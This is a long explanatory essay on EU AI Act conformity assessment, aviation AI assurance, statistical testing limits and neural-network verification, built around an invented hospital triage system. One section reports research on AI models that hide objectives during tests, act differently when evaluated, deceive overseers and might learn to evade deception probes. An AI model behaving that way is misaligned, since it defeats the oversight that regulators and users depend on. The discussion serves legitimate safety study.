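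Ferrario proposes a more exact test. A system stays the same system if it keeps its technical function, its trustworthiness profile (the commitments it is supposed to meet) and its trustworthiness level (a score for how well it is meeting them). In the hospital case, the new constraints and explanations change the profile, so the old system no longer exists unless the provider planned for them. The Act's intended purpose and requirements correspond closely to the function and the profile, but the Act has no equivalent of the score. Ferrario thinks regulators need one, because reacting to every small drop in every measure would set off far too many alarms. A standardised score would work a little like a roadworthiness certificate, which combines many separate checks on a car into one verdict.

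Taken literally, the test is too broad because it makes a system new whenever its score changes. An update that halved the number of missed heart attacks would require a reassessment, just as one that doubled it would. Ferrario divides scores into broad bands so that small changes within a band don't count, but a large improvement would still move the system into a higher band and require a reassessment.

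The other difficulty is that a combined score lets one property make up for another. Suppose the score is the average of two marks out of 100, one for catching critically ill patients and one for explaining decisions. If the first falls from 97 to 90 and the second rises from 70 to 80, the average goes up by one and a half points while more than three times as many critically ill patients end up in the low queue. Ferrario requires providers to declare and justify their weightings, which would at least expose the problem. A separate minimum mark for catching critically ill patients would prevent it, but then that minimum would provide most of the protection, rather than the combined score.

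Under Article 25, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's obligations. If the hospital's engineers make such a change, the hospital becomes the provider of its own version and must assess it. The original company then has to hand over documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access. The amendment spelled out this help in more detail and allowed fines for refusing it. The rule will not be easy to apply when two organisations have been changing the same software in the same month.

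In Ferrario's case, the company has also sold the software to twelve hospitals. If one of them discovers a dangerous fault, it matters whether the other eleven have the same system. The Act has no test for this where the software is not part of a product with its own legislation. A company could give its products different names and screens, and argue that evidence about one does not apply to the others.

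Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, this exemption covers every later copy of the same "type and model", as long as at least one copy was lawfully on sale or in use before the deadline. A provider of triage software could therefore sell one licence in November 2027 and go on selling the same design for years without complying. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030, which would affect software for many public hospitals. Until then, the exemption gives companies a reason not to change old designs, even though some will need improvement.

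### Standards and the new timetable

A provider who wants to know what "appropriate" accuracy means will look for a harmonised standard. The European Commission explains that if the provider follows one, an authority that doubts the product has to show that it does not conform. Without a standard, the provider has to prove conformity itself. Each harmonised standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements, so that the provider can see what this presumption of conformity covers.

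The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It did not accept ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in organisations, as a substitute for the quality management standard, because ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals and definitions from the Act. The international standard is roughly meant to help a company run itself well by its own criteria, which a company can do without having procedures that ensure compliance with a particular law.

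The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late 2026 only the quality management standard, EN 18286, had reached the Official Journal, and the others, including the "AI trustworthiness framework", were still in development. A triage provider can therefore gain a presumption that its procedures are sound, but must make its own case that its software is accurate enough. The accuracy standard, once published, may help less than the provider hopes. It has to cover recruitment software and power stations as well as hospitals, so it is more likely to explain how to choose and report a measure than to set a miss rate for emergency triage.

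The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers changed this less than a month beforehand. Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June, and the Council of member states followed on 29 June. Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the changes between the political agreement and the final text as mainly technical. The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the readiness of the standards. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, which let companies plan ahead but mean the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready.

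Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only gained time. Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that an amendment presented as simplification left those demands in place. This is largely right for the triage provider. The requirements on risk, accuracy and oversight are almost word for word the same, and the main gains are sixteen more months to comply and some lighter paperwork for smaller companies.

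Whether this counts against the amendment depends on what was wrong with the Act. Delay doesn't fix excessive duties, but it helps if the duties were reasonable and providers lacked an agreed way to show they had met them, provided that the standards bodies use the time. The amendment's recitals focus more on the lack of an agreed method, but some of its changes do address excessive duties. By August 2027 the Commission must identify cases in which a product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and lift the overlapping duties, which could matter to makers of medical devices. Machinery is now almost entirely outside the Act's direct reach, and the Commission will write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law.

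### How aviation makes the term technical

Aviation has had this arrangement from the start. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to AI in aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is mainly responsible for working out the details. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness" (NPA 2025-07) in response to the same part of the Act that binds the triage provider. EASA invited comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

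EASA developed the method over several years, with a long concept paper in 2024 and a new one in June 2026. The 2024 paper starts from how the person and the system divide the work:

| Level | What the AI does | Triage equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Helps a person to perceive or analyse something | Highlights an abnormal heart rate |
| 1B | Supports a person's decision | Suggests a queue, which the nurse then assigns |
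| 2A | Carries out tasks that a person directs and oversees | Assigns the queue, while the nurse watches and can change it |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal, with roles that can shift | Discusses difficult cases with the nurse and reorders the queue as they go |
| 3A | Decides and acts on its own, though a person can override it | Runs the queue, with a nurse on call |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no possibility of override | Runs the queue alone |

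Higher levels bring more demanding requirements, and the 2024 paper covers only the first two levels. The AI Act deals with the same matter in one phrase, requiring oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Unlike an aviation company, which can look up its level, a triage provider has to decide what that phrase implies.

The company must then define the conditions in which the AI is supposed to work, which engineers call its operational design domain. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the domain might be daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, a paved runway and an approach within a certain range of angles. The system should also detect when conditions fall outside the domain, so that the pilots know not to rely on it. For a triage system, the domain might be adults with complete measurements, in a population whose pattern of illness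 resembles that in the training data. In Ferrario's hospital, software that monitored such a domain could have warned the staff when the outbreak began, before anyone needed to argue about whether the triage AI was still the same system.

Conventional aviation software gets its assurance from traceability. Engineers can link each piece of code to the requirement that it implements, and test it against that requirement. This does not work for a trained model, because nobody wrote its millions of numerical settings to satisfy anything in particular. EASA's answer, "learning assurance", applies the discipline to the data and the training instead:

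1. Set requirements for the model and for the data, based on the operating domain.
2. Collect and label the data, and check that they cover the whole domain and not only its easiest parts.
3. Keep the data for the final test separate from the data for training.
4. Choose the type of model and the measures of success, and record the reasons.
5. Train the model, then check its accuracy, its stability and how it copes with unusual inputs.
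6. Convert the model into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer, and check that it still behaves as it did in the laboratory.
7. Test the result against the original requirements.

Much of this is also in the AI Act, where Article 10 requires representative data and Article 9 requires tests. The two differ mostly in detail. Article 10 requires the triage provider to take account of the setting in which hospitals will use the software. Learning assurance requires the company to write that setting down as a set of ranges and conditions, and then show that there are enough data in each part of it, which an outsider can check by counting.

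EASA also set limits that the AI Act does not have. Aviation engineers grade each function by the worst effect its failure could have, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety. In 2024, EASA expected to restrict machine learning in functions of grades A and B until the industry had more experience with it. It also confined its guidance to models that learn before approval and then stay fixed, so a system could not keep learning from an airline's flights, and a new version would have to go through the process again. The AI Act, by contrast, allows high-risk systems to keep learning in use if the provider controls the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later training.

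These limits would be severe in a hospital. A missed heart attack can kill, so a strict equivalent of the grading might keep triage software out of emergency departments unless the nurse's checks were good enough to catch its mistakes. This caution suits aviation partly because flying without AI is already extremely safe, whereas emergency departments without AI already miss critically ill patients, and a rule that kept out better software would also lead to deaths. EASA also expects its specifications to maintain the current level of safety, and that standard would be easier to apply in hospitals. The triage system would have to miss no more critically ill patients than nurses do without it, which is a clearer standard than a residual risk that someone judges acceptable.

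"AI trustworthiness" adds no further duties once a company has met every specification. EASA could call the same document "specifications for machine learning in aviation" without changing any test. The term did somewhat influence the method's content, because the 2024 paper borrows an ethics assessment from the EU expert group's checklist. The assessment includes a question about whether pilots and controllers who work with AI will gradually lose the skills they need when it fails. Aviation safety specialists knew of that danger long before anyone wrote about trustworthy AI, but a list limited to the software's error rates would have left it out.

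## What does passing a conformity assessment show?

When the triage provider signs its declaration of conformity, regulators learn that someone checked something against the AI Act's requirements and was satisfied. What they can infer from this depends on who that person was and what they examined. CEN/CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the assessment of products, services, processes, management systems, organisations and people. For triage software, there are mainly three kinds of evidence.

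| Evidence about | What the assessor examines | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process | The company's procedures, and whether staff follow them | The company is organised to notice and correct mistakes | Whether this version of the software is any good |
| Documents | The technical file, including the provider's test report | The provider has considered the listed risks and made definite claims | Whether the claims are true |
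| Behaviour | How the software ranks patients whom the provider did not choose | An estimate of how often it fails on such patients | Rare failures, and other kinds of patient |

When a provider assesses itself under the Act, most of what it checks belongs in the first two rows. The technical file contains test results, but an inspector who reads it sees only the provider's account of them. EN 18286, the quality management standard, belongs entirely in the first row.

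The provider knows its software better than any outsider could, but it loses money if the software fails the assessment. A notified body has less to lose, although the provider chooses it and pays its fees. But an outside assessor who reads only the provider's file relies on the provider's honesty almost as much as a regulator who accepts a self-assessment. An independent assessment is much more informative when the assessor also has independent evidence, such as records from hospitals the provider has never worked with.

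### Eight visits to an implant factory

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German company, as its notified body. In 2003 EU law moved such implants into its highest risk class for medical devices. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) (*Schmitt*), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. During that period it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

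Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed in 2012, and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone. Two German courts rejected the claim, and a third asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body.

The law required TÜV Rheinland to examine the manufacturer's description of the design, audit its quality system on site and return periodically. A pass therefore meant that the design as described was acceptable and that the company had a suitable system for making it. Nobody had to check what was in the implants. The EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records.

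Notified bodies did have a duty to be alert. If evidence indicated that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The rule is sensible, but a notified body is unlikely to come across such evidence if it announces its visits and does not read the invoices.

The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, which the German appeal court had denied. But it left national law to determine when patients could claim compensation, so the same omissions might make a notified body liable in one member state but not another.

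The EU's stricter 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. Part of this is easy with software, because an inspector can compare the digital fingerprints of two files to confirm within seconds that a hospital is running the version the notified body assessed. But a provider can also replace the software in every hospital overnight.

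### Testing on patients nobody chose

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that evidence about behaviour should be the mandatory core of the EU's conformity assessment. (Doms works for TÜV Austria, which sells a certificate based on this approach.) They compare AI to a vegetable knife that worked well on the vegetables its makers tried, but cannot cut one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and fails most of the time outside the kitchen. Trained models can have similar gaps, and because nobody can predict them by analysing how a complicated model learned, someone has to measure how often the model fails.

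What they call "functional trustworthiness" requires three things:

1. **A defined domain.** The provider describes where the system will work, precisely enough that an independent engineer could draw a random case. For the triage software, this might be adults arriving at any public emergency department in Austria, at any hour, with a full set of measurements from specified sensors.
2. **Minimum performance.** The provider derives this from an analysis of the risks. Engineers often treat the likelihood of a failure as a given, but here they set it as a target, such as missing fewer than 1 per cent of critically ill patients.
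3. **A valid test.** Testers draw independent random cases from the domain and compare the results with the minimum.

No information about the test cases may reach the training process, even through the engineers who designed it. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject an official, fixed set of test cases. If certificates depended on such a set, providers would gradually learn what it contained and could prepare for it, as they can for an announced inspection.

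They also think regulating training data is futile, because a balanced training set does not guarantee an even-handed model and a deliberately unbalanced one sometimes produces a better model. They would test the finished model for bias instead.

The method also needs a correct answer for every test patient. Doctors would have to decide afterwards who had been critically ill. If they disagreed about 5 per cent of the patients, a claimed miss rate of under 1 per cent would not mean much.

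### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose that the software's true failure rate is *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

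*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 cases without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is just under 1 per cent.

However, only critically ill patients count towards a test of how often the software misses them. If 5 in every 100 arrivals are critically ill, 300 arrivals include about 15 such patients. Catching all 15 shows only that the software probably misses fewer than 18 per cent of them. To show that it probably misses fewer than 1 per cent, testers need 300 critically ill patients with no misses, which means about 6,000 arrivals. A department that sees 200 people a day would take a month to see that many. If the provider retrained the software every month, it would need 300 new critically ill patients each time, because any change can make the software worse.

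Even good software can easily fail a test that allows no misses. Software with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent would get through 300 critically ill patients without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 1.6 per cent, so the provider would be tempted to adjust the software and try again.

Repeated attempts can make a pass almost worthless as evidence. A version with a true miss rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. If the provider tests 20 such versions, each on fresh patients, the chance that at least one has a clean run is about 63 per cent. A regulator who saw only the successful report would be misled, even if no one had falsified a number. Drug regulators face the same problem, and deal with it partly by making companies register trials before the results are known.

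### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems have to be far more reliable than triage software. Aviation engineers commonly require that the most critical functions fail no more than once in a billion hours. By the same formula, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with a single unit.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, used a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that one unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

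Combining several systems that each fail fairly rarely may not get round this, because the systems may not fail independently. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, and do so independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

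The same caution applies to the nurse who checks the triage software. If the software misses 1 per cent of critically ill patients and the nurse alone would miss 5 per cent, together they could still miss as many as one in 100, because both can miss the same patients, such as someone with carbon monoxide poisoning and a normal oxygen reading. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 2,000, which is correct only if the software's errors and the nurse's are independent.

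Testing can still support more modest claims. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest", and a miss rate of 1 per cent is modest enough to test. The proposal by Nessler and colleagues therefore suits emergency departments much better than flight controls. In aviation, assessors have to rely more on evidence about process, design and training data, because no practical test can replace it.

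### The same software in a different hospital

The bound applies only to patients from the population that the testers sampled. Suppose the software misses 0.2 per cent of critically ill patients under 65 and 3 per cent of those over 65. At a city hospital where nine in ten critically ill patients are under 65, it misses 0.48 per cent overall and has about a one in four chance of passing the test with no misses. The provider then sells it to a hospital in a retirement town, where half of the critically ill patients are over 65. The same software misses 1.6 per cent there, so the claim that it misses under 1 per cent is false.

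Publishing results by age group would help a little. But only about 30 of the 300 test patients were over 65, and finding no misses among them supports only a claim that the miss rate for that group is under about 10 per cent. The test included no children, so its results support no claim about the miss rate for them.

Nessler and colleagues expect that their knife would also have a different failure rate in a commercial kitchen or in China, and they describe certification across such differences as an unsolved problem. Defining the domain still helps, because the second hospital could compare its own patients with the definition and see that it needs another test before relying on the result.

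### Did the final Act fill the gap?

Nessler and colleagues complained that the 2023 draft of the AI Act required a huge volume of documentation without setting any testable level of quality. It required a description of the system's "intended purpose", which is much looser than a domain from which someone could draw random cases. It also required "sufficiently representative" data, which they considered meaningless for test data unless testers had drawn the data at random after training. The draft did not clearly distinguish between fixed models, models that the provider regularly updates and models that change themselves.

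This criticism was slightly unfair, because the Commission's 2021 proposal already required providers to fix their test thresholds in advance. The final Act kept that rule and also requires data to suit the setting in which the system will be used. But the provider still chooses the threshold, and Articles 9, 10 and 15 do not require a random sample. A provider could define its domain loosely, choose an easy threshold, test on whatever records were available, and still argue plausibly that it had complied.

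The harmonised standards could supply some of what is missing, but work on the one for accuracy has barely begun. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate part on accuracy, less than 16 months before the triage provider's duties apply. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* summary describes that part as requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a pass mark for triage.

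Other drafts address some of the complaints. CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* defines ways to measure how representative a dataset is, and covers both training and test data. This would give "sufficiently representative" some definite meaning, although a dataset can match the population on every measured characteristic and still differ from a random sample on others. For computer vision, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* draft explains how to select, carry out and interpret evaluations. In the meantime, providers can use a guide to the accuracy duty published by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, though it is not legally binding.

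The standards may therefore go some way towards specifying a valid test, but someone else will probably have to set the minimum performance.

### Claims that more testing cannot support

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Even simple software doesn't always do this. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them.

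*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies this worry to advanced AI models. A model that conceals an objective during tests produces the same results as a model without that objective, so ten thousand clean results are no better than ten at distinguishing the two. Test conditions are in effect another population, like the city hospital, and the results do not carry over to ordinary use.

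They divide claims into those that behavioural tests can support and those that such tests cannot. A claim about the agent that manages hospital beds overnight could be of either kind.

| Claim | Can behavioural tests support it? | For the bed-management agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness or bias within stated limits | Yes | Men and women with similar needs wait about equally long for a bed |
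| Presence of a capability | Yes | It can book a scan without help |
| Absence of a hidden objective | No | It is not secretly trying to empty beds at patients' expense |
| Absence of deception | No | It never misleads doctors about why it moved a patient |

The division is useful but less clear-cut than it looks. A single success proves that a model has a capability, but a failure does not prove that the model lacks it, because the testers may have prompted it poorly or the model may have held back. A model that behaves differently under test could also treat men and women equally only during the test, so the first row also depends on the model behaving the same way outside it. Seth and Sankarapu note that models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that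 make monitoring possible are weakening.

The triage software is much less of a worry here because it has no plans of its own to conceal. Its developers could still rig it to pass the assessment, as Volkswagen's did with its diesel cars in emissions tests.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu also argue that laws and policies already demand claims that can't be supported. They rank the levels of access an outside assessor might have, from watching a model's outputs, through reading documents about it, to inspecting its inner workings and training. For each legal or policy text, they estimate how much access its accepted evidence presupposes and how much outside evaluators can usually get. They call the difference the "audit gap".

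Their inventory has 21 rows, of which 17 cover laws, guidelines and codes from 13 jurisdictions and four are for comparison. They colour a row green if outsiders can already verify what it calls for, amber if better access arrangements could make this possible, and red if verification would take access that independent evaluators do not yet have at scale. Sixteen rows are amber and three are red. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is part green and part amber, and a UN resolution has no colour. The row for the EU AI Act's articles on human oversight, providers' duties and conformity assessment is red.

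Their best example from the Act is the requirement that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. The Act does not specify how to check that an interpretation is correct. A triage screen might show that a patient's age mainly determined the ranking when the model had relied mostly on heart rate. An inspector who saw a clear and plausible explanation could easily pass the system.

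The colours depend heavily on judgement, though. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. They refer to four red rows, but the inventory has only three. They also colour the United Arab Emirates' AI strategy amber without recording what access it presupposes.

More seriously, they give California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, the same access rating as the EU's rules for such models, but colour SB 53 red and the EU rules amber. The red comes from an extra step in which they infer what a law "implicitly" assumes. They take California's requirement that developers report on their assessments of catastrophic risk to imply that developers must be able to establish that a model has no hidden objectives. But a developer could meet that requirement by publishing an alarming assessment, without proving that its model is safe. Articles 9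 to 15 of the AI Act also don't require the triage provider to show that its software has no hidden objectives.

Seth and Sankarapu recoloured five disputed rows to test their overall finding, and it held. But the test did not vary their inferences about what laws assume, which are the most disputable part of the analysis. They acknowledge that many regulators deliberately settle for an accountable process because nobody could verify the outcome completely, but they reply that legal texts still overstate what the process delivers. They may be right about some texts, but the inventory does not establish this for most of them.

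The argument about hidden objectives does not depend on the inventory. A regulator would be wrong to treat the bed-management agent's clean test record as proof that it had no hidden objective, whatever the statute required.

As a remedy, they propose adding evidence from inside the model. One source of such evidence is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. But if only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, there would still be about ten false alarms for every deceptive response caught.

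They propose a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier would repeat such measurements, along with two other kinds of internal evidence, and check the results against thresholds that the provider did not set. The verifier would publish the result even if it could not reproduce the measurements. They concede that developers might learn to train models to do well on the probes, which would bring back the original problem in a more technical form.

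### What an assessment is still good for

Defenders of conformity assessment can reply that its main purpose is to make companies look for faults that nobody tried to hide, which are common in released software. A provider who has to state a miss rate in the technical file may discover that nobody has measured it.

Even a small test will usually find a common fault. Suppose the software treats a blank oxygen reading as zero, and one patient in 20 arrives without a reading. The fault has an over 99 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 random cases. A fault that affected one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in those cases, but it would do far less damage in the first week than the common one.

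An assessment also establishes what the provider has promised and who is responsible for it. If the triage provider signs a declaration with a stated miss rate, it will find it harder to argue later that the hospital should have known the software was worse. This was useful even in the PIP case. The approved design set a definite standard for the implants, and Schmitt's argument about the invoices depended on it, because the invoices could reveal the wrong silicone only if the design had already specified which silicone to use.

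## What is a verifiable safety property, and which ones can be proved today?

Testing triage software shows how it treated the patients in a sample, while a mathematical proof can cover every possible combination of patient readings within stated limits. But a proof requires an exact statement, and much of what people want from the software is hard to state exactly.

### Properties, specifications and proofs

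A property is a statement about a system that is either true or false. Engineers usually write it as a precondition, which defines the inputs the property covers, and a postcondition, which defines what must then be true of the output. For the triage software's oxygen rule, the precondition might be that the patient is an adult with a full set of measurements and a blood oxygen reading below 90 per cent. The postcondition is that the software chooses the high queue. A specification usually contains many properties. A proof of a property is a series of steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules, that ends with the conclusion that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition.

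A verifiable safety property must be relevant to safety and precise enough for an independent party to check. "The software puts patients first" is too vague to check. "The software always outputs one of two labels" is precise, but software could satisfy it and still be unsafe, for example by labelling every patient low priority.

The word "verified" is rather inexact. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things even by the narrower phrase "formally verified". The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Luke Ong and other scientists drafted for an AI safety conference, defines verification as providing "justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. At least three kinds of evidence fit that definition.

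In the strict sense, formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input the precondition covers. If the provider proves the oxygen rule, no combination of age, pulse and temperature can put a patient with an oxygen reading of 85 in the low queue.

A statistical bound, such as one based on 300 test cases without an error, is a weaker claim because the software could still miss the next patient.

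People also use "verification" for checks on records or hardware. An inspector can confirm that nobody has altered the triage log, and some chips can sign a statement of which program they are running. Cryptographers have developed short proofs that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, which others can check without repeating the calculation. Such checks could assure a hospital that it is running version 4.2 of the software, but not that this version sorts patients well.

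### Local robustness

The property that researchers have studied most in neural networks is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change its classification. If *f* is the classifier and *x* is the list of one patient's readings, *f* is robust at *x* within distance ε when:

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ such that |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading *i*

Here *x*′ is any list of readings in which each reading is within ε of the patient's, after engineers put all the readings on a common scale. This property is useful to a hospital whose oxygen sensors can be wrong by two points, because an error of that size should not decide which queue a heart attack patient joins.

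Robust software is consistent but not necessarily correct. For example, software that puts everyone in the low queue is perfectly robust. The provider therefore has to prove robustness around patients whom doctors have already classified, and also check that the software classifies those patients correctly.

The proof also covers only readings close to those of the chosen patients. Suppose the software uses five readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the provider proves robustness within 0.05 of each of 400 past patients. Each proof covers a box with sides of 0.1, which is one hundred-thousandth of all possible combinations of readings, so the 400 boxes together cover at most 0.4 per cent. Patients are not spread evenly over the possible combinations, so more than 0.4 per cent of future patients would fall inside a box, but many would not. A proof of the oxygen rule does not have this limitation,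 because it covers every combination of readings that meets the rule's precondition.

### A proof for a very small network

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and then usually applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is an invented triage network with two inputs:

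*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

Let *x*₁ be the patient's breathing rate and *x*₂ the blood oxygen level, both rescaled. The software puts the patient in the high queue if *y* is positive. A patient at (1.0, 0.2) is breathing fast and has low blood oxygen. For this patient, *h*₁ is 0.8 and *h*₂ is 0.2, so *y* is 1.4 and the patient goes to the high queue.

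Now suppose that each reading could be wrong by up to 0.1, so that *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Does *y* stay positive? The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the smallest and largest possible value at each step:

1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0, so *h*₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.0.
2. *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lies between 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0 and 1.1 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.4, so *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.4.
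3. *y* cannot be lower than it would be with the smallest *h*₁ and the largest *h*₂, so it is at least 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8.

This proof covers all of the infinitely many combinations of readings, which no amount of testing could do. The same method gives a less useful answer when the readings are allowed to vary more.

| Each reading may move by | Lower bound on *y* from intervals | True minimum of *y* | Does *y* stay positive? |
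| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Yes, and the intervals prove it |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.2 | Yes, but the intervals do not prove it |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 | No |

At 0.3, the intervals give *h*₁ a minimum of 0.2 and *h*₂ a maximum of 0.8, so the bound is 2 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4. But *h*₁ reaches its minimum only when *x*₁ is 0.7, and *h*₂ reaches its maximum only when *x*₁ is 1.3. No patient has both breathing rates at once. The method combines the two values anyway because it bounds each unit separately, even though the units share their inputs.

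One remedy is to split the range of *x*₁ into pieces and compute the intervals for each. When *x*₁ is between 0.7 and 0.85, *y* is at least 0.05. When *x*₁ is between 0.85 and 1.0, or between 1.0 and 1.3, *y* is at least 0.2. These pieces cover every case, so the bounds prove the property.

Another remedy is to keep the formulas and treat each unit's active and inactive cases separately. In this range *x*₁ − *x*₂ is never below 0.2, so the first ReLU never changes its input. When the second unit is active, *y* equals *x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1, which is at least 0.7 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.2. When it is inactive, *y* equals 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is at least 0.4. The smaller of these bounds, 0.2, is the exact minimum of *y*.

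Neither remedy can work at 0.5, because the property is false. At (0.65, 0.7), *x*₁ − *x*₂ is negative, so *h*₁ is 0, while *h*₂ is 0.35. *y* is therefore −0.35, and the patient goes to the low queue.

A verification tool can therefore return a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". For this network, intervals alone prove the property up to a distance of about 0.23, but it is true up to 0.35. A regulator who treated everything unproved as unsafe would wrongly reject the network for any distance in between. A counterexample does not always indicate danger, either. The patient at (0.65, 0.7) is breathing more slowly than the original patient, has far more oxygen, and may well belong in the low queue. If so, the mistake was to require the property at that distance.

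### What researchers have proved about neural networks

Each ReLU unit can be active or inactive, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ cases. The small network above has four. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool, and tested it on 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, so it has up to about 10⁹⁰ cases, too many to check one by one. Reluplex splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. It proved, for example, that most of the networks never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is nearly straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. It found counterexamples to some other properties.

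Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Later tools do better in practice because they compute tighter bounds, split the problem into smaller cases, and run on graphics chips.

The main comparison of these tools is an annual competition. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 organisers set 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

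| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Advice stays within limits in stated situations |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Same classification if no colour value changes by more than 1/255 |
| Estimates of how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Robustness, monotonicity and "if-then" rules |
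| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same classification after changes to between one pixel value and all of them |

Parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training. The organisers can include a network that no tool handles well, so these sizes are not a measure of what the tools can verify. The VGG-16 problems range from changing a single pixel value, which is fairly easy to analyse, to changing all of them. Designers also simplify networks to make them easier for the tools to analyse. The two vision transformers have only two and three layers, and they classify about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary images correctly on a ten-category task, where good models exceed 95 per cent.

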